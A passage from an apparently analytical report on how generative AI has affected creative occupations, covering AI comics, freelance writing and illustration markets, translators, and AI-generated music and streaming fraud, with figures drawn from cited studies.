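Consistency may be only part of the reason. Comics also need a story, dialogue and page layouts, which may have put off people who wanted quick results. Readers waiting for the next chapter also have a reason to return to a particular artist. The low share of AI comics fits all these explanations, and Kim and colleagues didn't test them separately.

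Novels have the same problem with consistency. In Coral Hart's AI-written first drafts, for example, characters' eyes change colour. A formula novel has a familiar subject, like an illustration, but many of its details have to agree with each other, as in a comic.

### Competition or protest

Artists may also stop posting out of anger, or to keep companies from training models on their work. In November 2022 DeviantArt, another art site, introduced its own image generator and made its members' art available for training by default. *Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) reports that digital artists then published 21% fewer works relative to craft artists. NYU Stern's *When Adding is Subtracting* (2026) describes a study of two art sites, in which artists became less active on the site that launched an AI tool and more active on the one that banned AI art.

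Some of the decline on the stock-image site may have had a similar cause. Human-made uploads there fell by about 14% in the six months after the announcement, before the new policy took effect. The expected competition may have discouraged these sellers, or they may have objected to the policy and taken their pictures elsewhere.

Artists' protest can't easily explain the drop in bookmarks, since viewers make the bookmarks. It also doesn't explain why illustrations lost more bookmarks in the franchises that AI users drew most. Uploads are a worse measure of competition than bookmarks, because an artist who leaves a site in protest may be working as much as ever.

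### Drawing a comic with the models of 2026

The main technical change since 2022 is that image models now accept reference pictures. A user can supply a drawing of a character and ask for the same character in another pose. Google gives the example of Toongether, a webcomics app that used to rely on a specially trained model and several add-ons to keep characters recognisable, and now uses Gemini 2.5 Flash Image.

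Research systems store and reuse these references. In *MangaFlow*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe a system that splits a story into sections and keeps a description and pictures of each section's characters, setting and important objects. It plans the page layout, draws every panel from the stored pictures and adds the speech bubbles last. They found that this kept panels more consistent than asking a model for a whole page at once.

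Image models still make mistakes, though. When *LogiStory* (2026) tested models on *Three Little Pigs*, OpenAI's model mixed up the pigs' clothes, even though it had the best overall scores for consistency. *CANVAS* (2026), which uses a newer Google model to make storyboards for film scenes, lists faces and room layouts that change between shots and objects that vanish. A video made from such images would start with the same faults. Peng, Tang and Tai (2026), in *SyntheticManga*, call consistent characters a "largely unsolved" problem in manga.

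Each of these papers proposes a remedy, which is a reason to stress the problem, and newer models have since overtaken the ones they tested. *Improving Character Identity Consistency in Diffusion-Based Visual Story Generation* (2026), from November, still found characters drifting in every method it tried, but it built on an older open model. In *Improving Long-Form Manga Creation with AI*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, someone who had generated dozens of pages of a colour manga also found consistency between panels the biggest difficulty, though they praised the single illustrations.

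Readers have bought comics with AI-generated images. *My Dear Wife, Will You Be My Lover?*, a comedy about a married couple who no longer have sex, came out in December 2025 and disclosed that its images were AI-generated. Within weeks it topped the young adult chart of Comic C'moA, widely regarded as Japan's largest ebook shop, according to Unseen Japan's *How an AI Manga Became a Bestseller on Japan’s Largest e-Book Store*. Its creator, mamaya, had edited several hit series.

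Some readers complained of cramped panels and called the comic "face manga" because its characters rarely appear together. Drawing mostly faces may get around the difficulty of keeping backgrounds consistent, since there are fewer of them. Other readers said the comic was funny. The chart reflects clicks as well as sales, and an analysis cited by Unseen Japan attributes the comic's success to eye-catching thumbnails, a well-tried theme and mamaya's experience.

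One hit doesn't prove that comic artists have lost work, but the difficulty of keeping pictures consistent clearly no longer keeps AI comics off the market. Makers now have to do some checking and redrawing, and some readers will overlook any inconsistencies that remain. If the need for consistency protected comic artists on Pixiv in 2022, it protects them much less now.

### Anime portraits in China

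Three days after NovelAI launched its generator, hackers leaked the model, and people in China who couldn't use the paid service could run it for free. In *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023) studied the leak's effect on Mihuashi, a Chinese site where customers post a brief and a budget, then choose an artist. They compared orders for *tachie*, full-body portraits of anime characters, with orders for wallpapers, which they thought the model was unlikely to do well.

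They reported that prices fell by 64%, orders rose by 121% and revenue rose by 56%. Those figures can't all be right, because revenue is price times orders, and 0.36 × 2.21 = 0.80, a fall of 20%. As in the stock-image study, the percentages are really logarithmic coefficients. Converted, prices fell by 47%, orders rose by 235% and revenue rose by 76%, which is consistent:

0.526 × 3.35 = 1.76

Artists therefore earned about half as much per portrait, but the site had more than three times as many orders. Artists who had registered before the leak won 97% of the completed orders. Private customers accounted for about four fifths of the extra orders and two thirds of the extra revenue. Commercial orders also rose by 48%, while their prices fell by about 9%.

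Demand grew faster than prices fell, which would protect formula writers if it happened with novels. But private orders rose about nineteen-fold, which seems too large an increase to attribute to the leaked model alone. The comparison has only one category on each side, so anything else that affected portraits that winter, such as a promotion by the site, would look like an effect of AI. The prices are the lower ends of customers' budgets, and only about a third of orders were completed. The data stop in February 2023, less than five months after the leak, so newcomers had little time to compete.

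Later studies found that illustrators on Pixiv lost attention after the same generator launched, and that human sellers of stock images lost sales. Research summarised in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) also found 17% fewer freelance postings for image creation. None of these studies repeats the Chinese comparison over a longer period, so the early boom in orders may have been real but brief.

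Zhang and colleagues advised artists to embrace AI, but this has since become risky because many private customers want pictures drawn by a person. In *But Can You Draw It Live?*, Shen, Carrera and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people from a Chinese community that commissions anime characters through Mihuashi and other sites, often for birthdays or as avatars. Its members pay extra for pictures they believe a person drew, and they value talking to artists as they work.

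When a customer suspects AI, the two sides may settle it with a live drawing bet. The accuser chooses a subject, the artist draws it on a livestream, and other members vote on whether the artist used AI for the disputed picture. The stake can be two or three times the price of the commission. A live drawing shows that an artist has the skill, but it can't prove how she made an earlier picture. Shen and colleagues didn't measure how much extra customers pay or how many of them care, and they recruited people already involved in these disputes.

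### Game illustrators and cover artists

Commercial orders on Mihuashi hadn't fallen when the study's data ended in February 2023. Amber Yu, a freelance illustrator in China's games industry, began to receive fewer commissions that same month, according to 80 Level's summary of a Rest of World report. Companies now wanted her to fix small details in pictures for a tenth of her original rate. Xu Yingying, who worked at a studio making game art, thought two people could do the work of ten. Both accounts cover the first months of good image models, and neither shows how many jobs the industry lost.

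A survey by the Freelance League of Japan suggests more limited damage among creative workers in general. About 12% of the manga artists, illustrators and others who answered had lost income to AI over the past year, and 2.7% had lost more than half their income, according to The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI*. Some said clients had cut fees, shortened deadlines and asked them to use AI tools. The figures combine several professions, so they don't show whether illustrators did worse than manga artists, as the Pixiv results would predict.

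The evidence on book illustrators is mostly individual stories. Cheung's *Is the panic over AI art overblown?* reports that Zhang Wei, a Chinese freelancer, agreed to draw 65 characters for novels at 120 yuan (about $18) each. The client liked his first draft and paid for it at once. Days later, the client told him it would use an AI tool for the rest instead, and showed him the results.

Evidence about cover artists is mostly indirect. In BookBub's 2025 survey, almost half of the authors who used AI used it for cover art, which is roughly a fifth of everyone surveyed. Some of them would otherwise have hired an artist, and others would have used a stock photograph. A cover is a single picture that readers first see as a thumbnail, so it has little of the protection that comics had. Covers for a series are harder because the same heroine may have to appear on every book, but an author can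 now give the model the first cover as a reference.

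## Freelance writers, translators and others: which creative jobs lost most

Freelance sites record every job that clients advertise on them, so they are better evidence of how much work an occupation has lost than stories from individual illustrators. Chin, Kala and colleagues found in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) that on Upwork, one of the largest of these sites, content-writing jobs such as blog posts, marketing copy and product descriptions fell more than twice as fast as jobs in general between early 2023 and early 2025. Video and animation jobs grew by about a third relative to the whole site.

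### ChatGPT use and freelance jobs

Three of the six authors work for OpenAI and three for Upwork, and both companies benefit if businesses believe that chatbots and freelancers work well together. The paper stresses that freelancers still have a role. The fall in writing jobs doesn't help either company make that case, so that finding is probably not wishful thinking.

For 63 kinds of work, Chin and colleagues divided each one's share of ChatGPT conversations in late 2025 by its share of Upwork ads in early 2023. A high ratio means that people use ChatGPT for the work a lot relative to how often they used to advertise it. If clients were simply using ChatGPT instead of freelancers, work with a high ratio should have lost share on Upwork and work with a low ratio should have gained it. This was true of 43 of the 63 kinds. Another 14 lost share despite a low ratio, and six gained share despite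 a high one.

If ChatGPT had made no difference, roughly half of the 63 would have fitted the pattern by chance, so 43 is fairly good evidence of a link. The method also makes a link slightly harder to find, because both the ratio and the change in share are calculated from the 2023 figure. A kind of work that happened to have few ads that spring would seem to combine heavy ChatGPT use with later growth.

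A growing share of jobs doesn't necessarily mean more work. If the total number of jobs on the site fell by 30% while video editing's share grew by a third, there would be about 7% fewer video editing jobs than before (0.7 × 1.33 ≈ 0.93).

Clients have continued to cut back on writing. The table shows each kind of work as a share of all Upwork ads in the first half of the year. The 2025 shares come from subtracting the changes that Chin and colleagues report.

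| Kind of work | 2025 | 2026 | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 1.84% | 1.27% | −31% |
| Professional and business writing | 0.51% | 0.41% | −20% |
| Web and mobile design | 5.84% | 5.16% | −12% |
| Art and illustration | 1.24% | 1.10% | −11% |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.61% | 10.47% | −1% |
| Video and animation | 8.60% | 9.98% | +16% |

Art and illustration made up 5.9% of the ChatGPT conversations but only 1.1% of the Upwork ads, yet illustration lost share much more slowly than content writing. Many of those conversations probably didn't replace a freelancer, since someone who asks for a cartoon of her dog was unlikely to hire an illustrator anyway. Graphic design hardly lost any share, perhaps because clients wanted a finished brochure or presentation, not just a picture.

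### Job ads in the months after ChatGPT

Earlier studies had found that writing jobs declined soon after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who is AI replacing?*, compared ads for writing and coding with ads for work that needs more manual skill. Within eight months, writing and coding ads had fallen by 21% relative to the others. According to The Decoder, the study covered 1.4 million ads, and the fall for writing alone was about 30%. Ads for image creation fell by 17% after image generators came out.

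In *Winners and losers of generative AI*, Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025) sorted more than 3 million ads from a large freelance site into 116 groups according to the skills clients asked for. With a language model's help, they labelled 12 groups as substitutable, meaning someone with no expertise could get work of similar quality from a chatbot. They classed another 45 groups as unaffected because ChatGPT could give only limited help. These included much of graphic design, since the first version of ChatGPT couldn't make pictures.

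By September 2023, ads in the substitutable groups had fallen by 24% relative to the unaffected ones. Some of this gap came from growth in the unaffected groups, which gained 17%. According to the study's coefficients, ads for substitutable work changed by

e^(0.16 − 0.28) − 1 = −11%

so the number of such jobs did fall, but by less than half of the headline figure. (The paper gives the fall as 7% because it subtracts one percentage from the other.)

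The losses were concentrated in short jobs. Ads for substitutable work lasting up to three weeks fell by 25% relative to unaffected work of the same length. The estimated fall was 13% for jobs of three to nine weeks, 11% for those of nine to 18 weeks and 6% for longer ones, but each of these smaller falls could be due to chance.

Writing "About us" pages for company websites fell 59% and writing for estate agents fell 52%, two of the steepest falls. Blog writing, a much larger group, fell 20%. But Teutloff and colleagues found no significant fall in fiction writing, editing or scripts for explainer videos. They warn that estimates for single groups are uncertain, partly because some groups were already growing or shrinking before ChatGPT. They chose the labels in 2024, when copywriters were widely known to be losing work, although they tried to judge only what ChatGPT could do at its launch.

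The fiction result is the closest these studies come to covering formula writers. Clients seeking fiction writers on a freelance site presumably include publishers of genre ebooks who want ghostwriters, and they had not yet replaced those ghostwriters with chatbots by September 2023. Models have since become much better at writing long stories, so the same clients may now use a chatbot instead.

### Fewer clients, but no flood of new writers

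On Amazon, human authors face a growing number of competing books, many by newcomers. Freelance writers could have lost work in the same way if ChatGPT had let thousands of people who can't write offer to write blog posts. The rival explanation, that open markets matter more than formula, would then apply to freelance writers too.

The number of applicants per ad did rise by about 22% for substitutable work. But the number of ads fell so much that the total number of applications must have stayed roughly the same. Teutloff and colleagues subtract one coefficient from the other:

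0.20 − 0.28 = −0.08

This is a fall of about 8%, small enough to be due to chance. Applicants faced more competition because there were fewer jobs. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, found much the same on a leading freelance platform between September 2021 and August 2023. Both jobs and bids fell in the kinds of work most exposed to language models, but jobs fell further.

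The losses look like substitution, with clients writing their own copy in ChatGPT, rather than dilution by newcomers. Freelance sites had been open to newcomers for years before ChatGPT, so their openness alone can't explain why clients suddenly stopped advertising jobs. These losses are better evidence for the original argument about easily copied work than anything from the book market.

Liu and colleagues found that freelancers from other fields started bidding for programming jobs, which ChatGPT had made easier to do. These jobs paid about $345 on average, compared with $239 for other jobs. Writers who lost clients could therefore start competing with programmers for work.

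### Highly rated freelancers

In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) studied about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. After ChatGPT came out, the monthly earnings of writers, editors and proofreaders fell by 5.2% relative to those of freelancers in less affected occupations. The earnings of designers and artists fell by the same percentage after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out earlier in 2022.

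These losses are much smaller than the 30% fall in writing ads, but the data cover only five months after ChatGPT's release and leave out anyone who had closed their account by April 2023. Hui and colleagues report that the number of jobs per month fell by only 2%, which probably understates the loss. Most freelancers get no new job in a typical month, and their formula for handling those months makes the 2% hard to read as an ordinary percentage. A writer's chance of starting any job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about a tenth of its usual level.

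Hui and colleagues then compared freelancers by their past earnings, number of jobs, success rate, hourly rate and whether they had Upwork's "Top Rated" badge. None of these seemed to reduce the losses. Weaker evidence suggested that the most successful freelancers lost more than the others.

Clients did not drop the weakest writers first, and the best writers lost work too. One possible reason is that clients who only need an adequate product description gain little from an excellent one. They also save more by dropping a writer who charges $60 an hour than one who charges $15. On this view, quality protects a writer only if the buyer notices it and needs it, as a novelist's readers might.

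An Upwork badge is also an imperfect measure of quality. It shows that previous clients were satisfied, which can depend as much on meeting deadlines as on writing well. Hui and colleagues also couldn't see what kind of writing each person did, and the top freelancers may have specialised in jobs that ChatGPT did well.

Newer data suggest that clients have become less interested in a freelancer's record. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (2026), Siddiq and Zhang studied 49,610 Upwork freelancers who won 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. They trained a model to predict how many contracts each freelancer would get, then calculated how much each part of their profile contributed to the prediction. In the job categories most exposed to AI, the contribution of skills, credentials and reputation fell by about 7.8% compared with unexposed categories, while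 the contribution of price rose by 1.1%.

Clients in exposed categories also moved towards cheaper freelancers. These changes were modest, but they were largest at the end of the period, more than three years after ChatGPT's release. The main weakness is that Siddiq and Zhang had each freelancer's credentials and hourly rate only as of March 2026, and used them for earlier years too. They covered all kinds of freelance work, so writers may have fared better or worse than average.

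Skill may still help people escape these losses by moving to different work, though that doesn't help writers who want to keep writing. Liu and colleagues found that the freelancers who moved into programming mostly had high ratings and good earnings. Teutloff and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lysyakov and Viswanathan in which less successful designers left a design site when image generators arrived, while more capable ones moved to more complex work.

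Demirci and colleagues found that the writing and coding jobs that remained were more complex and better paid. Average pay may have risen because low-paid jobs disappeared, even if no client paid more than before. For example, if a site has five jobs at $50 and five at $200, the average is $125. If four of the $50 jobs disappear, the average rises to $175.

### What clients tell freelancers

Clients can also use AI to bargain for lower prices. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers between May and August 2025. One who offers design and marketing said that clients proposed a lower price and explained, "I can do this with AI, too". If she accepts, she earns less even though AI has done none of the work. This loss would not show up in a count of job ads.

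Another freelancer said people he knew had an informal rule that nobody should design a logo for less than $5, but by 2025 people were charging $1 to $3. He blamed inexperienced newcomers first, then AI and template sites such as Canva. Competition from newcomers may have hurt designers of cheap logos at least as much as image generators did.

These are personal accounts from mid-2025, mostly by students whom Hasan found through acquaintances and Facebook groups. Only three of the 30 people mentioned pressure on prices. Sixteen said AI was replacing freelance work, but 11 of those 16 thought it threatened others, such as beginners or people in another trade. This is another reason to be wary of the Cambridge survey's ranking of genres by risk.

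### Salaried jobs and artists' pay

Ramp, which supplies company cards and expense software, argues in *AI's first substitution* that freelancers are the easiest workers to stop paying, because a company can let a contract end without severance and each job is usually a single task. Stevens (2026) reports in *Payrolls to Prompts* that the share of spending by Ramp's business customers that went to freelance marketplaces fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025. However, the figures start a year before ChatGPT's release and cover every kind of freelance work.

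A salaried copywriter also answers emails, goes to meetings and deals with colleagues, so a model that writes the copy replaces only part of the job. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* argues that employment statistics may therefore miss the early effects. The employer could let the copywriter do other things, or wait until somebody leaves and not replace them.

Studies of wages have found much less damage than studies of freelance ads. Research reviewed by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that AI's effects on workers in Denmark were smaller than 1%. In the first years after ChatGPT, American wage data show no clear fall in pay for the artistic occupations most exposed to language models, compared with less exposed ones. Working hours in these occupations changed more clearly than pay, while estimates of employment are less certain, with some suggesting slower growth.

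This is consistent with the platform studies. Average pay covers only people who still have work, so if the worst-paid illustrators leave, the average rises. Comparing artistic occupations with one another would also miss any loss they all shared. But the wage data do rule out a general collapse in artists' pay during that period, which a reader of only the freelance studies might have expected.

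Job ads for ordinary employment are harder to interpret. The Dallas Fed found in September 2026 that Texas employers, including those that predated ChatGPT, had advertised fewer jobs in occupations that AI can automate. However, companies hired many remote workers during the pandemic and may simply have hired fewer afterwards. In *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand*, Cerina, Nobili and Rosso (2026) found a gap in job ads that a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute to ChatGPT, but the gap disappeared once they accounted for how easily people could do each job remotely.

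This objection also applies to writing and illustration, which are easy to do from home. It applies less to the studies of freelance sites, because nearly all the jobs there are remote, including the comparison jobs.

### Translators: growth before decline

Translators have competed with machines for much longer than other writers have. The number of translators and interpreters in the United States grew by 49.4% between 2008 and 2018, or about 4% a year, according to official figures quoted by Michigan Public (2024), even though free machine translation was available throughout and improved a good deal around 2016.

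Machine translation may still have reduced the work available to translators. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google released its Translate app. In places where more people used the app, fewer people worked as translators than would otherwise be expected. The total number of translators could rise at the same time because demand for translation was growing for other reasons.

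The growth has since ended. The number of translators has fallen markedly in five years, and their share of American employment is almost 20% below its peak, according to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*. There is no unaffected group to compare this figure with, but the timing and the platform evidence both point to AI as a cause. Translation's history is also a warning to romance writers who take comfort from their genre's steady sales, because an occupation can grow for a decade while machines are already doing some of its work.

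Teutloff and colleagues estimated from freelance job ads that demand for translation fell 23% for Western European languages but held up better for Arabic and Hebrew. Models have far more training text in Western languages and perform better in them, so this difference supports the premise that models copy best what is plentiful. But demand for Spanish localisation, which includes adapting a text to local readers, didn't fall significantly even though models are trained on a great deal of Spanish. Plentiful training text therefore isn't enough by itself to make demand fall.

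Job numbers also don't show changes in translators' work. Many now do post-editing, correcting a machine's translation for a lower fee than they would charge to translate the text themselves. Suppose a translator earns $50 an hour by translating 500 words at 10 cents a word. If post-editing pays 5 cents a word, she has to correct 1,000 words an hour to earn the same. If she corrects 700, she earns $35 an hour but still counts as an employed translator.

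In *From Producing to Validating*, Rajpal (2026) argues that the lower fee is often unfair, because finding an error in fluent but inaccurate text can take more care than doing the translation. In interviews for a study still in progress, freelancers said that clients now also hire them to repair AI-written text, for less than those clients used to pay for original work. Rajpal expects even this work to disappear as models make fewer mistakes. The paper is a short position statement and gives no figures on pay.

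Work at the top of the translation market seems safer. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) says that machines threaten low-value translation, but that clients still need excellent translators for the most demanding texts. It also mentions what it calls anecdotal reports of a shortage of subtitlers, because so many have left over poorly paid post-editing.

### How the occupations rank

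The table puts the occupations with the strongest evidence of substitution first. The last three rows contain little or no evidence of it.

| Occupation | Best study | Size of effect | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copywriters and content writers | Demirci and colleagues; Chin and colleagues for later years | About 30% fewer ads within eight months; share of Upwork ads down by another 31% in the year to early 2026 | Ads compared with less affected work; shares of ads |
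| Translators | Teutloff and colleagues | 23% fewer ads for Western European languages | Ads compared with unaffected work; supported by employment figures |
| Illustrators and other image makers | Demirci and colleagues | 17% fewer ads | Ads before and after image generators |
| Voice actors | Hasan | Not measured | One freelancer's description of AI as "a big problem" |
| Fiction writers for hire | Teutloff and colleagues | No significant fall by September 2023 | Ads compared with unaffected work |
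| Video editors and animators | Chin and colleagues | Up by about a third relative to all ads | Shares of ads |

Stock-image sales and the drop in bookmarks on Pixiv add to the evidence from freelance ads that illustrators lost work. Copywriters still rank first for losses because separate studies found large losses soon after ChatGPT's release and their share of the work was still shrinking in 2026. Voice actors may have lost a great deal, since a synthetic voice can read a short advertisement at almost no cost, but the evidence is one interview, which can't show how much work they lost.

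Ranking jobs by exposure to AI would give a different list. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), poets, lyricists and creative writers have the highest average exposure of any occupation, at 0.839, ahead of writers and authors in general at 0.782. Yet the largest measured losses are in writing "About us" pages. Hardly anyone knows or cares who wrote such a page, whereas people who buy poetry usually want a particular poet's work, even though a model can write a poem in seconds.

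### Short, separable, specified and unsigned

The work that clients stopped advertising tends to be short, separable from the rest of the client's business, and simple enough for a brief to specify nearly all of it. It is also usually unsigned, so the buyer isn't paying for a name. A plumber's "About us" page is an example. The plumber supplies the facts, gets 300 words back and puts them on the website, where they don't have to be consistent with any other text.

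The evidence is strongest for job length, because Teutloff and colleagues directly compared jobs of different durations. The other three features are inferred from which kinds of work lost most. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues propose a similar way to distinguish simple tasks from complex ones, based on how much knowledge a task requires, how clear its goal is, how much it depends on other tasks and how much context it needs. Stephany (2026) likewise argues in *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it* that freelancers with interchangeable skills are the easiest to replace.

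Short work is usually also easy to specify and unsigned, so nobody can yet say which of these features matters most. A study could help by comparing newspaper columns with sponsored articles of the same length, since readers know the columnist's name but rarely the copywriter's.

Formula makes writing easier to replace mainly by shortening the brief. But a romance is much longer than a product description, and each chapter depends on the ones before. A ghostwritten romance therefore falls between copywriting and a novelist's own work. Like a copywriter, the ghostwriter gets an outline and no credit, but she has to keep a story consistent for 200 pages. The difficulty of doing this protects her less as models improve at it, while a novelist with loyal readers is still protected by her name.

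### The novelist's other income

British novelists in the Cambridge survey reported losing income to AI, some of it from side work such as copywriting and translation. The freelance studies make this plausible, although they don't cover those novelists.

A novelist who earns $10,000 a year from her books and $20,000 from copywriting would lose $6,000 if her copywriting income fell by 30%, in line with the ads. She would lose less than a third as much from her novels, $1,700, if that income fell by 17%, as average launch revenue did for self-published books with no AI text between 2023 and 2025.

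The 30% may be too high for an established copywriter with regular clients. If her copywriting income fell by the 5.2% that Hui and colleagues found, she would lose only $1,040, less than she would lose from her novels. But that figure covers only the first five months, and clients have kept cutting back since.

A writer who produces both advertising copy and novels is likely to lose the copywriting first. Her client can try a chatbot and cancel her next assignment the following day, without asking whether readers will object. To replace her novels, somebody has to produce whole books, get them noticed on Amazon and persuade her readers to choose them over hers. The dates fit this order. Ads for writing jobs had fallen sharply by the middle of 2023, while average launch revenue for novels with no AI text rose slightly in 2024 and fell only in 2025.

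A novelist who loses her copywriting work to AI may have to take a job that leaves less time for books. She would then publish fewer novels, even if no reader had ever chosen an AI novel over one of hers. The effect depends on how much she relies on side work, so writing formula fiction may offer some protection. A romance writer who publishes six books a year and lives on the royalties probably relies less on side work than a literary novelist who publishes one every four years.

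## Background music, short serial dramas and other template media

Most pop songs follow a template at least as strict as a romance novel's, with verses, a repeated chorus and an ending after about three minutes. Music generators such as Suno turn a one-line prompt into a finished song in seconds. Streaming services receive huge numbers of these songs, but few people play them. This suggests that formula alone does not put creative work at risk, since musicians would otherwise be losing their audience to these songs.

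### AI songs on streaming services

Deezer, a French streaming service, has run its own AI detector since the start of 2025. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days. These tracks account for 1% to 3% of streams. According to an Apple executive quoted by AppleInsider, more than a third of new tracks at Apple Music were entirely AI-generated, but they made up less than 0.5% of listening. Spotify, the largest service, hasn't published comparable upload figures (The Next Web, *Spotify will badge AI artist profiles*). It removed over 75 million spam tracks in the year to September 2025, but spam tracks aren't necessarily AI-generated.

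Tidal, a smaller service, found that 43% of the tracks it received over 90 days in late 2026 were wholly AI-generated. *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music* (Giella, 2026) reports that the share of new deliveries passed 60% on 6 November. AI tracks make up only 6.3% of Tidal's whole catalogue, or about 27 million tracks, and 96% of them had no plays in the preceding three months, according to GeekRadar's *Tidal will remove fully AI-generated tracks* (2026). Tidal will start deleting wholly AI-generated tracks on 9 December.

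Many human recordings go unplayed too. Luminate, a music data company, found that about a quarter of all tracks on streaming services had no plays in 2023. Tidal's 96% is far higher, but it covers only three months on one small service, where a track has less chance of being played than in a year across all services.

So far, AI has added to the supply of new music without shrinking the rest of it. In September 2025 Deezer received about 30,000 AI tracks a day, 28% of its deliveries, and by June 2026 it received about 75,000, or 44%, according to PPC Land. The number of other tracks delivered each day therefore went from

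30,000 × 0.72 ÷ 0.28 ≈ 77,000

to

75,000 × 0.56 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 95,000

which is a rise of about a quarter. Deezer's detector may have missed some AI tracks, but musicians clearly hadn't stopped releasing songs. The same was true of authors on Amazon.

Poor sound doesn't explain why so few people play AI songs. In a 2025 blind test for Deezer, 97% of participants couldn't tell two AI songs from a real one. If passing meant labelling all three correctly, someone tossing a coin for each song would pass one time in eight. Only 3% of participants passed, so many must have mistaken AI songs for human ones.

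The services' rules explain part of the gap. Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, and Tidal stopped paying royalties on them in July 2026. Apple's figure is harder to explain this way, since the executive gave it in April. Apple did not announce a "Made With AI" label for listeners until August, according to Barmack (2026) in *Apple Music's Big AI Test*.

New songs also compete with all the old ones. People play their favourites hundreds of times, whereas a romance reader who finishes a novel needs another. This may be one reason AI has done so much better in books, where it accounts for about a fifth of recent sales in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample. The two shares aren't directly comparable, though, because the sample contains only novels released since 2023, while streams include decades of older music.

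AI songs have still reached many people in small doses. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that 74% of streaming users in eight countries thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. But of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% had at least one such track in their playlists. That is compatible with very little listening. If someone has saved 420 songs, and each has a 0.2% chance of being AI-generated, the chance of having at least one is

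1 − 0.998⁴²⁰ ≈ 57%

### Songs for bots

Many of the plays that AI songs do get come from bots. Most streaming services share out a pool of money according to plays, much as Kindle Unlimited does with pages, so fake plays take money from real musicians. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, with using bots to stream hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs. According to the indictment, he had calculated that 1,040 bot accounts could each play about 636 songs a day. At half a cent per play, they would earn

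1,040 × 636 × $0.005 ≈ $3,307

a day, or $1.2 million a year. He needed a great many songs because a billion plays of one song by an unknown artist would attract attention, while a few thousand plays each of many songs might not.

This kind of fraud doesn't depend on the music being formulaic, because a bot will play anything. Recordings of static might have worked nearly as well for Smith, who needed a cheap supply of tracks and a service that let him upload them under invented names.

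Deezer found that up to 85% of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. If that is still true, genuine listening to AI tracks could be as little as 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams, which is close to Apple's figure. Deezer excludes fraudulent streams from its royalty calculations. Apple withheld payment for as many as 2 billion fraudulent streams in one year, not all of them for AI music, and has doubled its penalties to between 10% and 50% of the royalties involved (Music In Africa, *Apple Music flags 2 billion fraudulent streams amid AI audio surge*).

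Deezer's figures don't prove its conclusion that fraud is the main purpose of uploading AI music. A few people with bots could account for most of the streams while thousands of hobbyists upload songs that nobody hears. Deezer also sells its detector to other companies, which gives it a reason to emphasise fraud. The unplayed tracks on Tidal don't show whether fraud is the main purpose either, because nobody had a reason to send bots to them after Tidal stopped paying.

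### Invented singers and anonymous composers

A few AI acts have found audiences. Fortune (2026) reports that The Velvet Sundown, a band that didn't exist, attracted many listeners in 2025, and that its creators distributed AI-generated photos of the members. Consequence's *Spotify to Label AI Artists with AI Persona Badge* reports that Sienna Rose released ten albums between September and December 2025 and had three songs on Spotify's Viral 50 chart before people asked whether she was an AI artist. Barmack argues that fans fall in love with artists as well as songs, and both acts gave listeners an artist to follow, though they are only a tiny fraction of the AI music available.

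Spotify now marks invented performers with an AI Persona badge and keeps them out of its recommendations. Spotify says the badge is about the artist's public identity, "not about how the music was made", so a real singer could generate every note with AI and avoid it. The badge also depends largely on artists declaring themselves, and anyone running a fake band has a reason not to.

Tidal has taken down over 65,000 tracks suspected of impersonating other artists, according to Giella. An impostor who uses a real singer's name doesn't have to win over any listeners if the singer's fans find the track while searching for her.

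Many people who listen to background music never learn who made it. In 2024 the Swedish newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* reported that one composer, Johan Röhr, had released more than 2,700 songs under more than 650 names, and that the songs had about 15 billion streams. Many were calm instrumental pieces for Spotify's mood playlists. Someone who puts on a playlist to sleep doesn't need an artist to follow. Röhr's success shows that listeners accepted anonymous music long before machines could have made most of it, and that they would probably accept machine-made music too.

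Production music, which companies license for advertisements, videos and podcasts, is even more exposed to AI. A maker of training videos might want 60 seconds of cheerful ukulele with no singing. That brief fits on one line, dozens of tracks would meet it, and viewers won't ask who played the music. Website copy had the same features, which made it easy for clients to generate themselves.

Streaming figures can't measure the damage to production music. A video maker who generates a ukulele track puts it straight into the video and may never upload it to Deezer or Apple Music. A composer loses a licence fee, but AI music's share of streams doesn't change. The nearest comparison is stock images, where human sellers lost sales after a site allowed AI images.

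Pop stars and composers of background music both work to templates, so formula can't explain why AI could replace the composers more easily. The composers' anonymity explains it better. Ordinary streaming services have so many AI songs because the songs cost little to make and release, but most of these new tracks have hardly any listeners, so they draw few away from other musicians.

### Forecasts of musicians' and screenwriters' losses

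In 2024 CISAC, an international federation of societies that collect royalties for authors and composers, published a forecast with the consultancy PMP Strategy. It estimated that by 2028 generative AI would put at risk 24% of music creators' revenue, about €4 billion a year, and 21% of audiovisual creators' revenue. CISAC's members campaign for AI companies to pay for the works they train on, so a high estimate helps their case. Deezer took part in the study and still quotes it.

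The music forecast assumed that by 2028 AI would account for about 20% of streaming services' revenue and 60% of the revenue of music libraries, the companies that license production music. Streaming is well short of 20%. If Deezer paid for every AI stream, including the fraudulent ones, other musicians would lose at most 3% of the royalty pool. That share would have to grow nearly sevenfold in two years to reach 20%.

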